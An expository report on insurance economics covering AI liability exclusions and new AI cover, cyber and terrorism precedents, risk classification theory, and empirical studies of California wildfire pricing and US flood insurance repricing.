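Insurers have little data on liability for harm caused by AI systems, because businesses have used generative AI for only a few years and few claims have been settled. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies don't mention AI, which could leave claims in dispute. If a firm's chatbot gives a customer bad advice, for example, the claim might fall under the firm's professional liability, cyber or general liability policy, although no insurer set a price for that risk.

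Many insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms that many US insurers use, filed optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from commercial general liability insurance, which covers businesses for injury or damage to others. The clauses took effect in January 2026. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance also filed exclusions, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

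The exclusions vary widely in scope. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used public documents to compare 55 ways AI can cause losses with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They judged that a Berkley exclusion for directors' and professional liability removes cover for 39 of the 55. The ISO clause clearly removes cover for only three, although courts could read its phrase "arising out of" more broadly.

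Insurers have begun adopting generative AI exclusions, but it is hard to judge how widely. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of these exclusions in force in August. That is few in a country with millions of businesses, though the count may not cover the whole market. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, warns that any business using generative AI in its work may have a gap in its cover that its broker hasn't noticed. By November, exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

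Meanwhile, other insurers have started to sell the cover. Leung and colleagues list these specialist products among others:

| Start | Seller | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Munich Re | Backs a vendor's guarantee that its AI model will perform as promised |
| April 2025 | Armilla, with Lloyd's insurers | Liability for AI errors, with a limit raised to $25 million in January 2026 |
| July 2025 | AIUC | Up to $50 million of liability cover for AI agents, linked to an audit |
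| January 2026 | Testudo, backed by Lloyd's | AI liability for mid-sized firms |
| March 2026 | HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability for small businesses |

The first four sellers mostly offer capped cover, and the caps are small compared with the worst losses a large company could cause. The contracts may also cover less than the public descriptions suggest. Leung and colleagues counted a loss as covered if a product page named it, and they say that a test based on policy wording would find much less cover.

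Leung and colleagues distinguish risks that insurers choose not to cover from risks they can't cover. Using six criteria adapted from Berliner, they rate hallucinations, which are false statements by AI models, as insurable. General insurers exclude hallucinations, but several specialists cover them. Leung and colleagues therefore treat the exclusions as a choice about which policy should cover a risk, not as proof that the risk is uninsurable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects businesses to buy back the cover they have lost.

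The exception is a failure at a company whose AI model thousands of businesses use. If 1,000 of them each had $5 million of cover and one faulty update harmed them all, insurers could owe $5 billion at once. Leung and colleagues rate this risk as failing the tests of independence, bounded loss and affordable premium, and found no public product that covers it across many customers. The risk resembles that of computer parts that all fail together, for which the surveyed actuaries set prices nine times as high when they were unsure of the failure rate. More claims data would help insurers estimate how often such failures happen, but the losses would still arrive together.

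### The excess and surplus lines market

According to Rosanes's report on contractors, no "admitted" product replaces the excluded AI cover. In the United States, an admitted insurer holds a licence in the state where it sells a policy, and generally has to file its prices and policy wording with the regulator. The excess and surplus lines market is for risks that admitted insurers won't take. Its insurers don't need approval for most of their prices and wording, so they can write an unusual contract quickly, charge what they think it is worth and revise the contract the next year.

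The customer usually must buy through a specially licensed broker, who in many states must first show that admitted insurers have declined the risk. Large commercial buyers are often exempt from that step. If the insurer fails, the state fund that pays claims for bankrupt admitted insurers generally doesn't cover its policyholders. Lloyd's, the London market in which groups of investors back specialist underwriters, is one of the largest sellers, and several of the new AI policies depend on its capital. The market also insures fireworks makers, demolition firms and, increasingly, homes in wildfire areas that ordinary insurers have left.

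The third survey by Kunreuther and colleagues covered excess and surplus lines specialists as well as reinsurers. For a risk of defective products with a 0.5% chance of loss, they asked for the equivalent of about $8,500 per $1 million of cover when the probability and size of the loss were clear, and about $16,900 when both were uncertain, against a fair price of $5,000. For an activity without a loss record, expensive cover from the excess and surplus lines market is often the only cover available, and the business must be able to afford it.

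### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance went through a similar sequence some years earlier. In 2015, Biener, Eling and Wirfs assessed cyber risk against Berliner's criteria in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, using 994 cyber losses from a database of companies' operational losses. Two years later, Kubitza wrote that most insurers were still staying out of the market because data were scarce and the risk kept changing. He cited an estimate by Lloyd's and the modelling firm Cyence that insurance would cover only 17% of the economic loss if hackers took down a major cloud provider. The 95% range for that loss was $15.6 billion to $121.4 billion.

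Cyber risk also had a silent phase. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world and led to claims under policies that did not mention hacking. Lloyd's then required insurers to state whether their policies covered or excluded cyber losses, a step that Leung and colleagues compare to today's AI exclusions. Some exclusions from that period moved the risk into separate cyber policies, where insurers could price it.

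Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, drove claims up sharply in 2020. Insurers raised prices, lowered limits and refused applicants without basic security measures such as two-step logins. Prices began to fall in 2023, after the worst of the claims had passed and new capital had entered the market. By then insurers had data on what an ordinary attack costs and which precautions work, so this part of the history supports the view that insurers become more willing to cover a new risk as they gain experience with it.

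The risk that one attack will hit many customers at once has not gone away in the same way. Pain's *Cyber Risk Accumulation* (2023), a report for the insurers' research body the Geneva Association, still described a large gap between losses and cover, and listed scarce loss data and complex links between companies among the reasons. That year Lloyd's began to require standalone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks. So far, as cover for a single company's losses has become cheaper, insurers have set firmer limits on cover for losses that could hit many customers at once.

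### Tanks, satellites and terrorism

Kunreuther and colleagues put satellites in the same class as new products. For both, an insurer knows roughly what a loss would cost but has too little experience to know how likely one is. They considered underground storage tanks harder to insure, because both the chance and the cost of a leak were uncertain. The United States had about 1.5 million regulated tanks, and the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that at least a quarter were leaking. Cleanup could cost from $7,500 to over $1 million.

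Few insurers offered cover for the tanks, and one industry witness told Congress that it was "an unknown risk". A test costing about $1,000 could have supplied much of the missing information, but many small owners preferred not to pay for one. An insurer that accepted untested tanks might therefore have attracted owners who had reason to fear the result. Cover eventually came mainly from state funds, financed by fuel taxes and fees, whose implied premiums were about 10% of what commercial insurers would have charged. Private insurers therefore had little reason to enter the market, even after testing became common.

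Before September 2001, US insurers considered terrorist attacks so rare that they largely ignored the risk in their policies. As Kubitza recounts, the attacks on the World Trade Center suggested that the odds had changed, but gave insurers only one observation for estimating the new odds. Insurers and reinsurers then excluded terrorism or severely restricted cover for it. Cover became widely available again after Congress agreed in 2002 to share the largest losses, not because insurers had collected more claims.

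### Whether machine learning caused the refusals

The AI exclusions involve machine learning mainly as a risk that insurers decline to cover. Leung and colleagues and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attribute the exclusions to unclear wording, losses nobody had priced and the chance that many customers will claim at once, not to the models insurers use for pricing. Business insurance of this kind still relies largely on human underwriters, according to Pichon of LexisNexis.

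Machine learning could indirectly make new activities harder to insure. Insurers have limited capital and put it where they expect the best return for the risk. If machine learning makes car and home insurance more predictable, those lines need less capital per policy and may earn more on it. Managers would then ask for a higher return from a new line that they can't model, or stop offering it. Something similar happens when capital runs short for other reasons. Kunreuther and colleagues cite research on the US liability insurance crisis of the mid-1980s, which suggests that insurers short of capital cut back most on the risks that are hardest to estimate.

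In the earlier example, if better returns elsewhere raised the return that investors require from 10% to 12%, the capital charge on the uncertain portfolio would rise from $107 to about $128 per policy, and the whole premium would rise by only about 2%. The effect would be larger only if insurers rationed capital instead of pricing it. The effect could also be the opposite, since predictable lines need less capital and leave more for other lines, and competition in car insurance tends to pass better predictions on to customers as lower prices. None of the studies above measures how insurers moved capital between lines after adopting machine learning.

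Insurers refused risks long before they used machine learning. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, attributed the failure of private cover for floods, nuclear accidents and pollution partly to uncertain probabilities. In 1957 US insurers set up pools to share liability for nuclear power plants, under a law that also gave government a role in the largest losses. Tank owners, day care centres and people in earthquake zones struggled to get cover in the 1980s and 1990s, when underwriters worked with much simpler tools.

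Insurers may not start covering a new activity even as claims data build up. They did for ordinary cyberattacks, but owners of underground fuel tanks got cover through public funds, and terrorism cover returned with a public guarantee. The AI insurance products on sale are too new to have much of a claims record, so their sellers are relying on audits, performance tests and caps instead. If those methods work, the ordinary errors of AI systems could become insurable, as ordinary cyberattacks did. A failure that hits thousands of companies at once looks more like a nuclear accident or terrorism, for which insurers needed either a shared pool or government backing.

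## What finer risk classes do to a shared pool

Liability for AI systems is hard to price because there are few claims. Home insurers have plenty of claims, and the worry there is that they can now distinguish between houses in a district where they used to charge everyone the same price. In the simplest case, the average premium stays the same, but some households pay more and others pay less. Economists disagree about whether this does harm, largely because they make different assumptions about what households know.

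### A pool of 1,000 homes

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 homes, each worth $300,000, 800 have a 0.5% chance of a total loss each year and 200 have a 3% chance. The insurer expects four losses a year among the safer homes and six among the riskier ones, which together cost $3 million. Leaving loadings aside, a single annual price for everyone is $3,000. If the insurer learns which homes are riskier, competition pushes the price to $1,500 for the safer homes and $9,000 for the riskier ones.

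The insurer still collects $3 million, because the 800 safer households save $1,500 each and the 200 riskier ones pay $6,000 more each, which is $1.2 million in both cases. Finer classes have raised premiums only for the 200 riskier households, which are not data-poor. They pay $9,000 because the insurer knows a good deal about their homes.

Finer risk classes do not necessarily raise the price for households without data. If the insurer has records for only half the homes, and having a record is unrelated to risk, the 500 homes without records include about 400 safer and 100 riskier ones. Their average expected loss and their price therefore both stay at $3,000. The price rises only if homes without records are riskier on average, as in the earlier example, where most of the safer owners could prove that their homes were safe.

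### Why people who don't know their class prefer the pool

Before anyone classifies the homes, each household knows only that it has an 80% chance of turning out safer and a 20% chance of turning out riskier. If its income is $60,000, the pool leaves it with $57,000 for certain. Classification leaves it with either $58,500 or $51,000, which also averages $57,000 when weighted by those chances.

A risk-averse household prefers the certain $57,000. Let U(w) be the value it puts on having w dollars. Risk aversion means that each extra dollar is worth a little less than the last, so the graph of U bends downwards (it is concave). The proof takes three steps:

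1. A concave curve never rises above its tangent. With m = 57,000, this gives U(w) ≤ U(m) + U′(m)(w − m) for every w.
2. Average both sides over the two possible outcomes. The average of w − m is zero, so the last term disappears.
3. This leaves 0.8 × U(58,500) + 0.2 × U(51,000) < U(57,000). The inequality is strict because the two outcomes differ and the curve bends between them.

The argument holds for any number of classes, as long as classification leaves the average premium unchanged. With logarithmic utility, the household would pay up to about $83 a year to stay in the pool. A household with an income of $20,000 would pay up to about $327, because an extra $6,000 is a much larger share of its income. Both would be paying to avoid classification risk, the risk that new information will move them to a more expensive class.

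Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, argued that information can destroy insurance if it arrives before people trade claims to an uncertain harvest. Suppose one farmer harvests only in wet years and another only in dry years. Before the season they can agree to share, so that both eat whatever the weather. If a perfect forecast arrives before they agree, the farmer who will have a harvest has no reason to share. The forecast destroys the insurance without increasing the total harvest. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. Economists now call this loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect.

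Information causes this harm only if it arrives before people insure. For markets in general, Hirshleifer thought it more realistic that information arrives afterward. Home policies usually last a year, though, so a new fire map comes out before owners buy the next year's policy. A contract that fixed the premium for 20 years would protect owners from increases based on the map, but home insurers rarely sell one.

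The proof also assumes that the two groups are equally rich. If the riskier homes mostly belong to wealthy people, such as hillside villa owners, classification shifts costs towards those who can best afford them, and a household that doesn't yet know which group it will be in might prefer classification. If the riskier homes belong to poorer people, the case for the pool is stronger.

### Prices that reward prevention

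Hirshleifer allowed that information has real value when people can act on it, as homeowners can by protecting their homes. Boomhower and Fowlie (2025), in *Welfare Impacts of Climate Risk Classification*, build this into a model of home insurance. A household spends on protection until the last dollar spent saves one dollar of premium. If p is the chance of a disaster and D(r) is the damage after spending r on protection, the household stops where −p × D′(r) = 1. In a pool, the premium reflects the average p, so riskier households spend too little and safer ones too much. With separate classes, each household faces its own p.

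Suppose that fire precautions cost $1,200 a year for each of the 1,000 homes and would cut the damage from a fire by a fifth, or $60,000. An insurer that pools the homes and assumes a 1% chance of fire for each would offer a $600 discount, so nobody would buy the precautions. With separate classes, the discount is $300 for safer homes and $1,800 for riskier ones, so the riskier owners buy them. Each riskier owner's annual cost, including the precautions, falls from $9,000 to $8,400, and the average across all homes falls from $3,000 to $2,880.

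The proof is no longer enough to decide between pooling and classification, because the average has changed. With the same logarithmic utility, the household on $60,000 now prefers classification by about $50 a year, while the household on $20,000 still prefers the pool by about $149. A grant for precautions in the 200 riskier homes would do better than either. It would buy the same prevention and bring each household's premium plus its share of the grant to $2,880, but only if something, such as a law, stopped rivals from attracting the safer owners. Boomhower and Fowlie also suggest grants and premium subsidies to keep the incentive without making the most exposed households bear the cost.

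### When customers know their own risk

So far the households have known no more than the insurer. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) assumes that customers know their own chance of an accident and insurers don't. Insurers set both the price and the amount of cover, and each customer buys one policy. The market is in equilibrium when no policy on sale loses money and any new policy would lose money.

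No shared policy can last in such a market. Suppose each owner in the example has $400,000 of wealth, including the house, and logarithmic utility. Everyone buys full cover at $3,000, and then a rival offers $200,000 of cover for $1,200. Safer owners prefer the smaller policy because they are unlikely to need the other $100,000 of cover, while riskier owners prefer to keep full cover. The rival makes a profit because it pays out an average of only $1,000 a year for each safer owner, while the shared policy, left with the riskier owners, loses money.

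Rothschild and Stiglitz show that only one pair of policies could be stable. High-risk customers get full cover at their own fair price, here $9,000. Low-risk customers also pay a fair rate, but their cover is limited to an amount that wouldn't tempt high-risk customers to switch, here about $95,000 for about $475. If the house is destroyed, a safer owner therefore bears more than two-thirds of the loss because the insurer can't check who is safe. The riskier owners gain nothing from this, since they pay what they would pay if the safer owners didn't exist.

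Even this pair fails when few customers are high-risk, because a shared price is then so low that everyone prefers a shared policy to the separate ones. But a rival can always draw low-risk customers away from a shared policy by offering slightly less cover, so the market has no equilibrium. Real insurers sell shared policies for years, which suggests that the model leaves something out. The model also fits home insurance imperfectly, because mortgage lenders require cover and few borrowers can signal that they are safe by insuring only a third of the house.

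### When classification helps

Suppose insurers in the Rothschild and Stiglitz market find a way to tell the homes apart. The safer owners can now buy full cover for $1,500, a gain worth about $410 a year to each of them. The riskier owners still pay $9,000, so nobody is worse off.

These are the same homes as in the pool at the start, and they end with the same two premiums. But the safer owners in the pool had been paying most of the riskier owners' costs, and that subsidy had already ended in the Rothschild and Stiglitz market.

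In practice, insurers sometimes misclassify customers. Hoy (1982) studied insurers that receive an imperfect signal of each customer's risk, such as a hazard map, and compared several possible starting points for the market. Classification helped some customers without hurting others only if neither risk group had been subsidising the other beforehand.

In 1986, Crocker and Snow showed that a ban on classifying by traits linked to risk is inefficient whenever classifying costs nothing, as *The Efficiency of Categorical Discrimination in Insurance Markets* (2011) recounts. The ban is inefficient in the sense that a government could lift it, tax the safer class and pay the riskier one, and leave everyone at least as well off. The 2011 paper extends the result to classification that costs money. Neither result implies that anyone will pay this compensation, and without it, riskier owners who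 were subsidized under the ban lose.

Insurers can also classify people by what they choose to do. Bond and Crocker (1991) showed in *Smoking, Skydiving, and Knitting* that basing insurance prices on the use of products that is correlated with risk can sometimes produce the same outcome as a market in which insurers know everyone's risk, while discouraging the risky habit.

Whether Hirshleifer's result or the later ones apply depends on whether customers know their own risk when they buy. If they don't, a shared price doesn't drive safer customers away, and classification only adds a risk that customers would pay to avoid, unless it leads them to take precautions. If they do, safer customers are already leaving or buying too little cover, and better information for insurers can correct this. A survey chapter, *The Theory of Risk Classification* (2025), adds that it also matters whether classification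 tells customers something new. For example, a medical test whose result the patient sees but the insurer may not use moves people from the first case to the second.

Rothschild and Stiglitz assume that customers know their own risk better than insurers do. That assumption suits long-term care insurance, because Hendren found that applicants know things insurers can't check. Boomhower and Fowlie argue that the opposite is true of disaster risk to homes. Fires and floods are rare and hard for owners to judge, while insurers have models built to assess them. If they are right, the case for finer prices depends more on prevention than on adverse selection by customers.

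### Wildfire prices in California

In *The Efficiency and Equity Impacts of Risk Classification in Catastrophe Insurance* (2026), Boomhower and Fowlie used data on California homes to test how much prevention finer prices would bring and who would pay for it. The figures here come from the 2025 draft.

Boomhower and Fowlie started with 100,000 single-family homes in 400 zip codes and weighted the sample to represent about 2.7 million. For each home, the data firm CoreLogic supplied an average yearly wildfire loss from thousands of simulated fire seasons. They then calculated what insurers would charge under different groupings of the homes, pricing each group at its average loss plus 18% for risk. These are calculated prices for the wildfire part of a policy, not actual premiums.

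With one price for all the homes, each would pay about $257 a year. Finer groups change that as follows:

| Homes grouped by | Number of groups | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County | 43 | −$81 | +$580 | +$1,285 |
| Wildfire risk score | 94 | −$48 | +$651 | +$1,538 |
| Zip code | 362 | −$128 | +$709 | +$1,605 |
| Census block group | 4,955 | −$172 | +$843 | +$2,001 |
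| Grid cell of about 1 km | 12,290 | −$178 | +$859 | +$2,196 |

Prices fall for at least half of the homes under every scheme. The increases fall on a small group because wildfire risk is uneven. The median home has an expected loss of about $60 a year, and a tenth of homes exceed $548. Grouping by census block, an area smaller than a zip code, raises the 99th-percentile price to nearly nine times the uniform price.

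The calculation treats CoreLogic's estimate as each home's true risk, so a home that CoreLogic's model misjudges counts as correctly priced. Boomhower and Fowlie acknowledge that noise may account for more of the price differences as groups get smaller, but they leave this out of their calculation. The finest scheme has only about eight sampled homes per grid cell. Leaving out noise matters for data-poor homes because the model is more likely to misjudge an unusual house.

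Per $100,000 of rebuilding cost, households in the top tenth of US incomes face about half the wildfire risk of those in the bottom four tenths. The gap is narrower per home, since richer people's houses cost more to rebuild. Boomhower and Fowlie couldn't see the owners' incomes, so they inferred them from census counts for small areas, and the estimates for the poorest groups are noisy because few such households own homes in these places. On average, finer pricing lowers premiums by about $100 a year for the wealthiest households and raises them by about $10 for poorer ones. The large losses fall on households of any income whose homes are in the most dangerous places.

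The study models one form of prevention, replacing wood mulch within five feet of the house and a short stretch of wooden fence with materials that don't burn easily. Earlier fire records suggest that clearing the space around a house cuts its chance of being destroyed in a fire by 12 percentage points. Homeowners in the model buy the upgrade whenever the premium savings over 40 years exceed the cost.

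The upgrade pays for itself only in roughly the riskiest fifth of homes. Almost none of those owners buy it under a single statewide price, but nearly the right number do when prices vary by census block group or grid cell. Moving from the statewide price to grid cells reduces expected losses from $21.1 billion to $17.8 billion at a cost of $1.7 billion, a net gain of about $600 per home in present value.

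The draft's abstract called the response limited, while the published abstract says that finer pricing increases the take-up of cost-effective measures. Both descriptions fit these numbers, because most of the expected loss remains even when every price is accurate. The real response would probably be smaller, since the model assumes that owners notice every saving and that insurers pass all of it on. Boomhower and Fowlie say that actual premiums don't fully reward precautions. On the other hand, the model leaves out the benefit to neighbours when one house doesn't catch fire, and the likely growth of the hazard.

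### The repricing of US flood insurance

The US government's National Flood Insurance Program has made a similar change with real customers. In 2018 it sold at least 90% of the country's residential flood policies, and it priced them largely by broad flood zones. In October 2021 it began to price each property separately, using three catastrophe models and the cost of rebuilding. New customers paid the full price at once, while existing customers moved towards it from April 2022, with most increases capped at 18% a year.

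Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky (2025), in *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake*, sorted zip codes into quarters by how far the median premium would eventually rise. They used the quarter with the smallest rises, up to 8%, as a comparison group, and tracked how far the number of policies elsewhere fell behind it by October 2024:

| Eventual rise in premium | New policies | Existing policies | New policies, poorest quarter of zip codes | New policies, richest quarter |
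|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–34% | −11% | −5% | −25% | −7% |
| 34–94% | −24% | −9% | −46% | −18% |
| Over 94% | −39% | −13% | −60% | −32% |

The last two columns are averages for May to October 2024. Among places with similar price rises, poorer areas lost much more cover. Some customers moved to private insurers, which gained 75,000 policies between the end of 2021 and the end of 2023, while the programme lost 224,000 residential policies. Even if every new private policy had replaced a federal one, 149,000 households would have dropped their cover.

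The reform also raised the general level of prices, so it is not a clean test of splitting a pool. The programme had been charging too little and owed the Treasury about $20 billion, so taxpayers had been paying part of the subsidy. The median zip code faced an eventual rise of 63%, whereas the average in the example of 1,000 homes stayed at $3,000. The figures show how people respond to paying more, but not how much of that response finer classes alone would cause. Neptune Flood's *The $2.6+ Billion That Remains* reports that the median cost for new customers also rose, from $593 in 2021 to $1,134 in 2026, though Neptune is a private insurer that competes with the programme.

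The old broad classes disadvantaged poorer owners too. According to USAFacts' *How have flood insurance premiums changed?*, the owners of two houses in the same floodplain could pay the same premium even if one house was worth far more, so owners of cheap houses paid too much for what they had to lose. Finer classes can correct this error as well as identify high risks.

When each customer's price matches their own expected loss, one customer leaving does not change the others' expected losses, so their fair prices stay the same. The people who left therefore did not start the spiral that critics of granular underwriting fear. The harm falls on the households that are now uninsured.

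The evidence on prevention is mixed. Boomhower and Fowlie cite research suggesting that the new prices are steering building away from the most flood-prone places. Gourevitch and colleagues point out that after earlier price rises, about a third of dropped policies ended when the home was sold, and the buyers were often less likely to insure. Those houses stayed in the floodplain but lost their cover.

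The decline in new policies seems to have levelled off, but existing policies were still declining in late 2024. In the areas with the steepest price rises, the full price is about 3.8 times the old one, and a policy whose price rises 18% a year takes about eight years to reach it.

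## When rival insurers have better data: wildfire cover in California

In the example of 1,000 homes, every insurer learned at the same time which homes were riskier. In practice, one insurer usually learns first, while its rivals keep charging the shared price and attract the homes that the better-informed insurer now charges more to cover. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. In insurance, the curse falls on an insurer that wins customers because it has underestimated their risk.

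California is a good place to look for the winner's curse because its home insurers differ widely in how finely they measure wildfire risk, and the state publishes each insurer's pricing rules.

### Two insurers in one zip code

Suppose a zip code has 1,000 homes. Half are on a valley floor and have an expected wildfire loss of $100 per home each year. The other half are along a canyon and have an expected loss of $500. Insurers A and B each cover 250 valley homes and 250 canyon homes, and owners move to whichever insurer is cheaper. Ignoring loadings, both insurers charge the zip-code average of $300. Then B buys a map that divides the zip code into small grid cells.

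1. B charges valley owners $100 and canyon owners $500, while A still charges everyone $300.
2. Valley owners move to B, and canyon owners move to A.
3. A now insures 500 canyon homes and loses $200 on each, or $100,000 a year.
4. A raises its price, but it loses money at any price below $500.
5. Once A charges $500, B can raise the valley price to just under $500 without losing a customer.

A's estimate of $300 was right for the zip code and wrong for the owners who chose A. If L is a home's yearly wildfire loss, the winner's curse is

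E(L | class, and the owner chooses A) − E(L | class),

which here is $500 − $300 = $200. The average premium has gone from $300 to almost $500, although no home has become riskier. If a third insurer bought the same map, competition would push the valley price back towards $100.

Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues (2024) ran a similar contest with real houses in *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?* They used CoreLogic's loss estimates for 100,000 homes, as Boomhower and Fowlie did in their study of finer prices. CoreLogic also gives each home a wildfire risk score from 5 to 100, based on slope, vegetation and similar features. Firm A prices by this score and Firm B by grid cells of one square kilometre. Owners start with a random insurer and switch only if they save more than $500.

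| Wildfire risk score | Average expected loss | A's loss per customer if it charges that average | Price at which A breaks even | Share of owners A keeps at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | $56 | $14 | $167 | 50% |
| 20–40 | $162 | $45 | $230 | 52% |
| 40–60 | $300 | $100 | $825 | 47% |
| 60–70 | $290 | $86 | $1,016 | 48% |
| 70–80 | $377 | $121 | $2,864 | 32% |
| 80–90 | $439 | $158 | $5,018 | 18% |
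| 90–100 | $871 | $575 | $9,382 | 0.1% |

The winner's curse grows with the score because homes with high scores differ more from one another. In the top class, insurer A can break even only by charging nearly 11 times the average loss, which almost nobody would pay. This is unravelling, in which a pool collapses step by step as its better risks leave. It happens here even though no customer knows more than the insurers do. The exercise assumes that insurer B charges exactly its expected cost and accepts every home.

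### What California insurers must file

Proposition 103, which California voters passed in 1988, requires insurers to get the state insurance department's approval before changing home insurance rates. The department checks that rates are not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. A request to raise rates by more than 6.9% is more likely to lead to a costly public hearing, and Boomhower and colleagues found that the 636 requests filed between 2008 and 2023 cluster at 6.9%.

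The rules also limited how insurers could use catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible fire seasons. An insurer could use a model to decide how much more to charge for a canyon home than for a valley home, but not to justify a higher overall rate. For that, it had to use the average of its own past catastrophe claims over at least 20 years. If its model forecast worse fires than those in the past, the insurer could not charge for the added risk in its overall rate.

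Each request includes the insurer's full pricing manual, and a filing can run from several hundred pages to more than 10,000. Boomhower and colleagues used these manuals to calculate what six large insurers, which together had 45% of the state's market, would charge for each home in the sample. They used the latest filings as of 2021 and assumed that every customer was a married 45-year-old with no children or recent claims who insured the house for its full rebuilding cost.

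### How six insurers priced the same houses

The five insurers that operate statewide charged similar prices on average, about $2,400 a year. But the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive of the six insurers for the same house averaged almost $1,500.

Much of the disagreement comes from how insurers sort homes by wildfire risk. State Farm, the state's largest home insurer, divides California into a grid of one-kilometre squares, about 12,000 of which appear in the sample. Liberty Mutual and USAA group zip codes into territories. Allstate and Nationwide use CoreLogic's risk scores, and AAA Southern California had only 19 risk classes.

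To judge whether prices matched the risk, the researchers estimated how much a fair premium should rise with expected loss. Each extra dollar of expected wildfire loss on a home costs the insurer that dollar plus the cost of holding capital against a bad fire year. They used Kreps's formula to estimate the capital cost for an insurer strong enough to survive all but the worst year in 250. It came to $0.18 per extra dollar for an insurer with 30% of the market in high-risk areas, a larger share than any insurer has. A fair premium should therefore rise by $1.00 to $1.18 for each extra dollar of expected loss.

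| Insurer | Wildfire classes in the sample | Share of the variation in expected loss that the classes capture | Rise in premium per extra $1 of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm | 11,946 | 82% | $1.10 |
| Liberty Mutual | 393 | 47% | $2.46 |
| USAA | 323 | 43% | $2.17 |
| Allstate | 94 | 18% | $2.87 |
| Nationwide | 30 | 16% | $3.42 |
| AAA Southern California | 19 | 13% | No reliable estimate |

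State Farm fits the benchmark, while the four other insurers with estimates charge at least about twice what it allows. The rivals' classes alone don't account for the difference, because State Farm's prices also rise by about $0.91 to $1.01 per dollar when the researchers sort the homes into those classes.

Allstate's price list shows that the extra money comes from homes with higher scores. Allstate, Nationwide and State Farm all charge close to the average cost of the class for homes with scores below 50, which CoreLogic calls low. Above that level, State Farm stays near the average, while Allstate charges about what the home at the 90th percentile of its class would cost to insure, and Nationwide charges still more. Most owners in Allstate's high-score classes would therefore pay far more than the cost of their own risk. An insurer would set prices this way if it expected to win mainly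 the riskiest homes in each class.

The estimates are firmer for some insurers than for others. State Farm's sample has only about eight homes per class, so its class averages are noisy, and random errors in expected loss make prices look less responsive to risk than they are. The researchers corrected for this with the state's own zip-code risk figures. The correction hardly changed the results for Allstate and Nationwide, which have many hundreds or thousands of sampled homes per class. It raised the estimate from $0.67 to $2.17 for USAA, from $0.65 to $2.46 for Liberty Mutual and from $0.36 to $1.10 for State Farm. The case against USAA's and Liberty Mutual's prices therefore depends heavily on the correction.

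AAA Southern California doesn't fit the pattern. Its classes capture the least about fire, so it should charge the steepest prices, but its estimated premiums fall as expected loss rises. Its filing dated from 2015, and the correction works badly with so few classes. The auto club group it belongs to had 6.9% of the state market in 2020 but only 0.2% in the riskiest fifth of zip codes, so few owners there were paying those prices.

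### The homes each insurer would win

The researchers next let each insurer compete against State Farm for every home in the sample at the prices in the filings, with the cheaper insurer winning. Allstate won 53% of the homes. In a regression on logarithms, these homes had expected wildfire losses about 50% higher than homes that looked identical to Allstate but went to State Farm. In dollars, the gap was $116 a year, or 38% of the average expected loss. For the other insurers, the gap ranged from $76 at Nationwide to $139 at USAA.

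When all six insurers competed, State Farm showed no winner's curse, and Allstate, USAA, Liberty Mutual and AAA Southern California showed about as much as before. Nationwide's winner's curse disappeared, probably because its prices in high-risk areas were so high that it won only 3% of the homes there.

Insurers can also protect themselves by refusing customers. In 2021 Allstate and Nationwide would not sell new policies for most homes with a risk score above 30, although CoreLogic counts scores up to 50 as low. State Farm accepted a much larger share of homes with high scores. The refused homes were often not high-risk, but an insurer that sees only the score can't tell which ones are. To raise prices enough to cover that uncertainty, the insurers would have needed the state's approval.

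### Why uneven information raises the average price

Boomhower and colleagues built a model of how everyone's premiums change when one insurer gets better data. The model has a single risk class, one large insurer, a group of small insurers, and owners who must all buy cover.

Suppose that expected losses in the class are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, that the large insurer has 20% of the customers, and that owners switch insurers only if they save at least $100. At first no insurer can tell the homes apart, and every owner pays $500. Then the large insurer buys a perfect fire model. The small insurers still have to charge a single price, p.

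1. For each home, the large insurer can charge p − $100 and win it from any rival, or charge p + $100 and keep it only if it is already a customer. Winning is worth more when p − 100 − l is greater than 0.2 × (p + 100 − l), where l is the home's expected loss. That holds for every home with l below p − $150.
2. Between p − $150 and p + $100 the large insurer keeps its own customers at the higher price. Above p + $100 it refuses.
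3. The small insurers are left with 80% of the homes in the middle band and all of those the large insurer refuses. They break even only when p is about $859.

In general, with highest loss M, switching cost d and the large insurer's share a, the small insurers' price is

p = M − d × √((1 + 3a)/(1 − a)).

The large insurer now charges $759 for every home with an expected loss below $709, including homes that cost it almost nothing. The average premium rises from $500 to about $793, and since claims have not changed, the extra $293 is the large insurer's profit. Owners of the safest homes pay more because only the large insurer knows which homes are safe.

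Under a price cap, insurers may withdraw instead of raising prices. If the state capped the small insurers' prices at $700, they would lose about $88 per customer and leave the market. A large insurer whose prices were also capped would then cover only some of the homeowners they had dropped. In the model, letting only the large insurer raise its prices can also drive out small rivals whose prices stay capped.

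If the small insurers knew only whether each home's expected loss was above or below $500, the average premium would fall from $793 to about $577. Prices for the riskier half of homes would stay the same, and the small insurers could break even in both halves. In this model, the remedy for homes whose insurers can't measure their risk well is to let more insurers see the data.

The $293 rise depends on there being only one informed insurer. The researchers note that competition between several would bring prices closer to cost. State Farm's filed prices do rise with risk about as fast as its costs, which the model does not predict for a lone informed insurer. The filings support the theory's account of less-informed insurers better than its account of monopoly profit.

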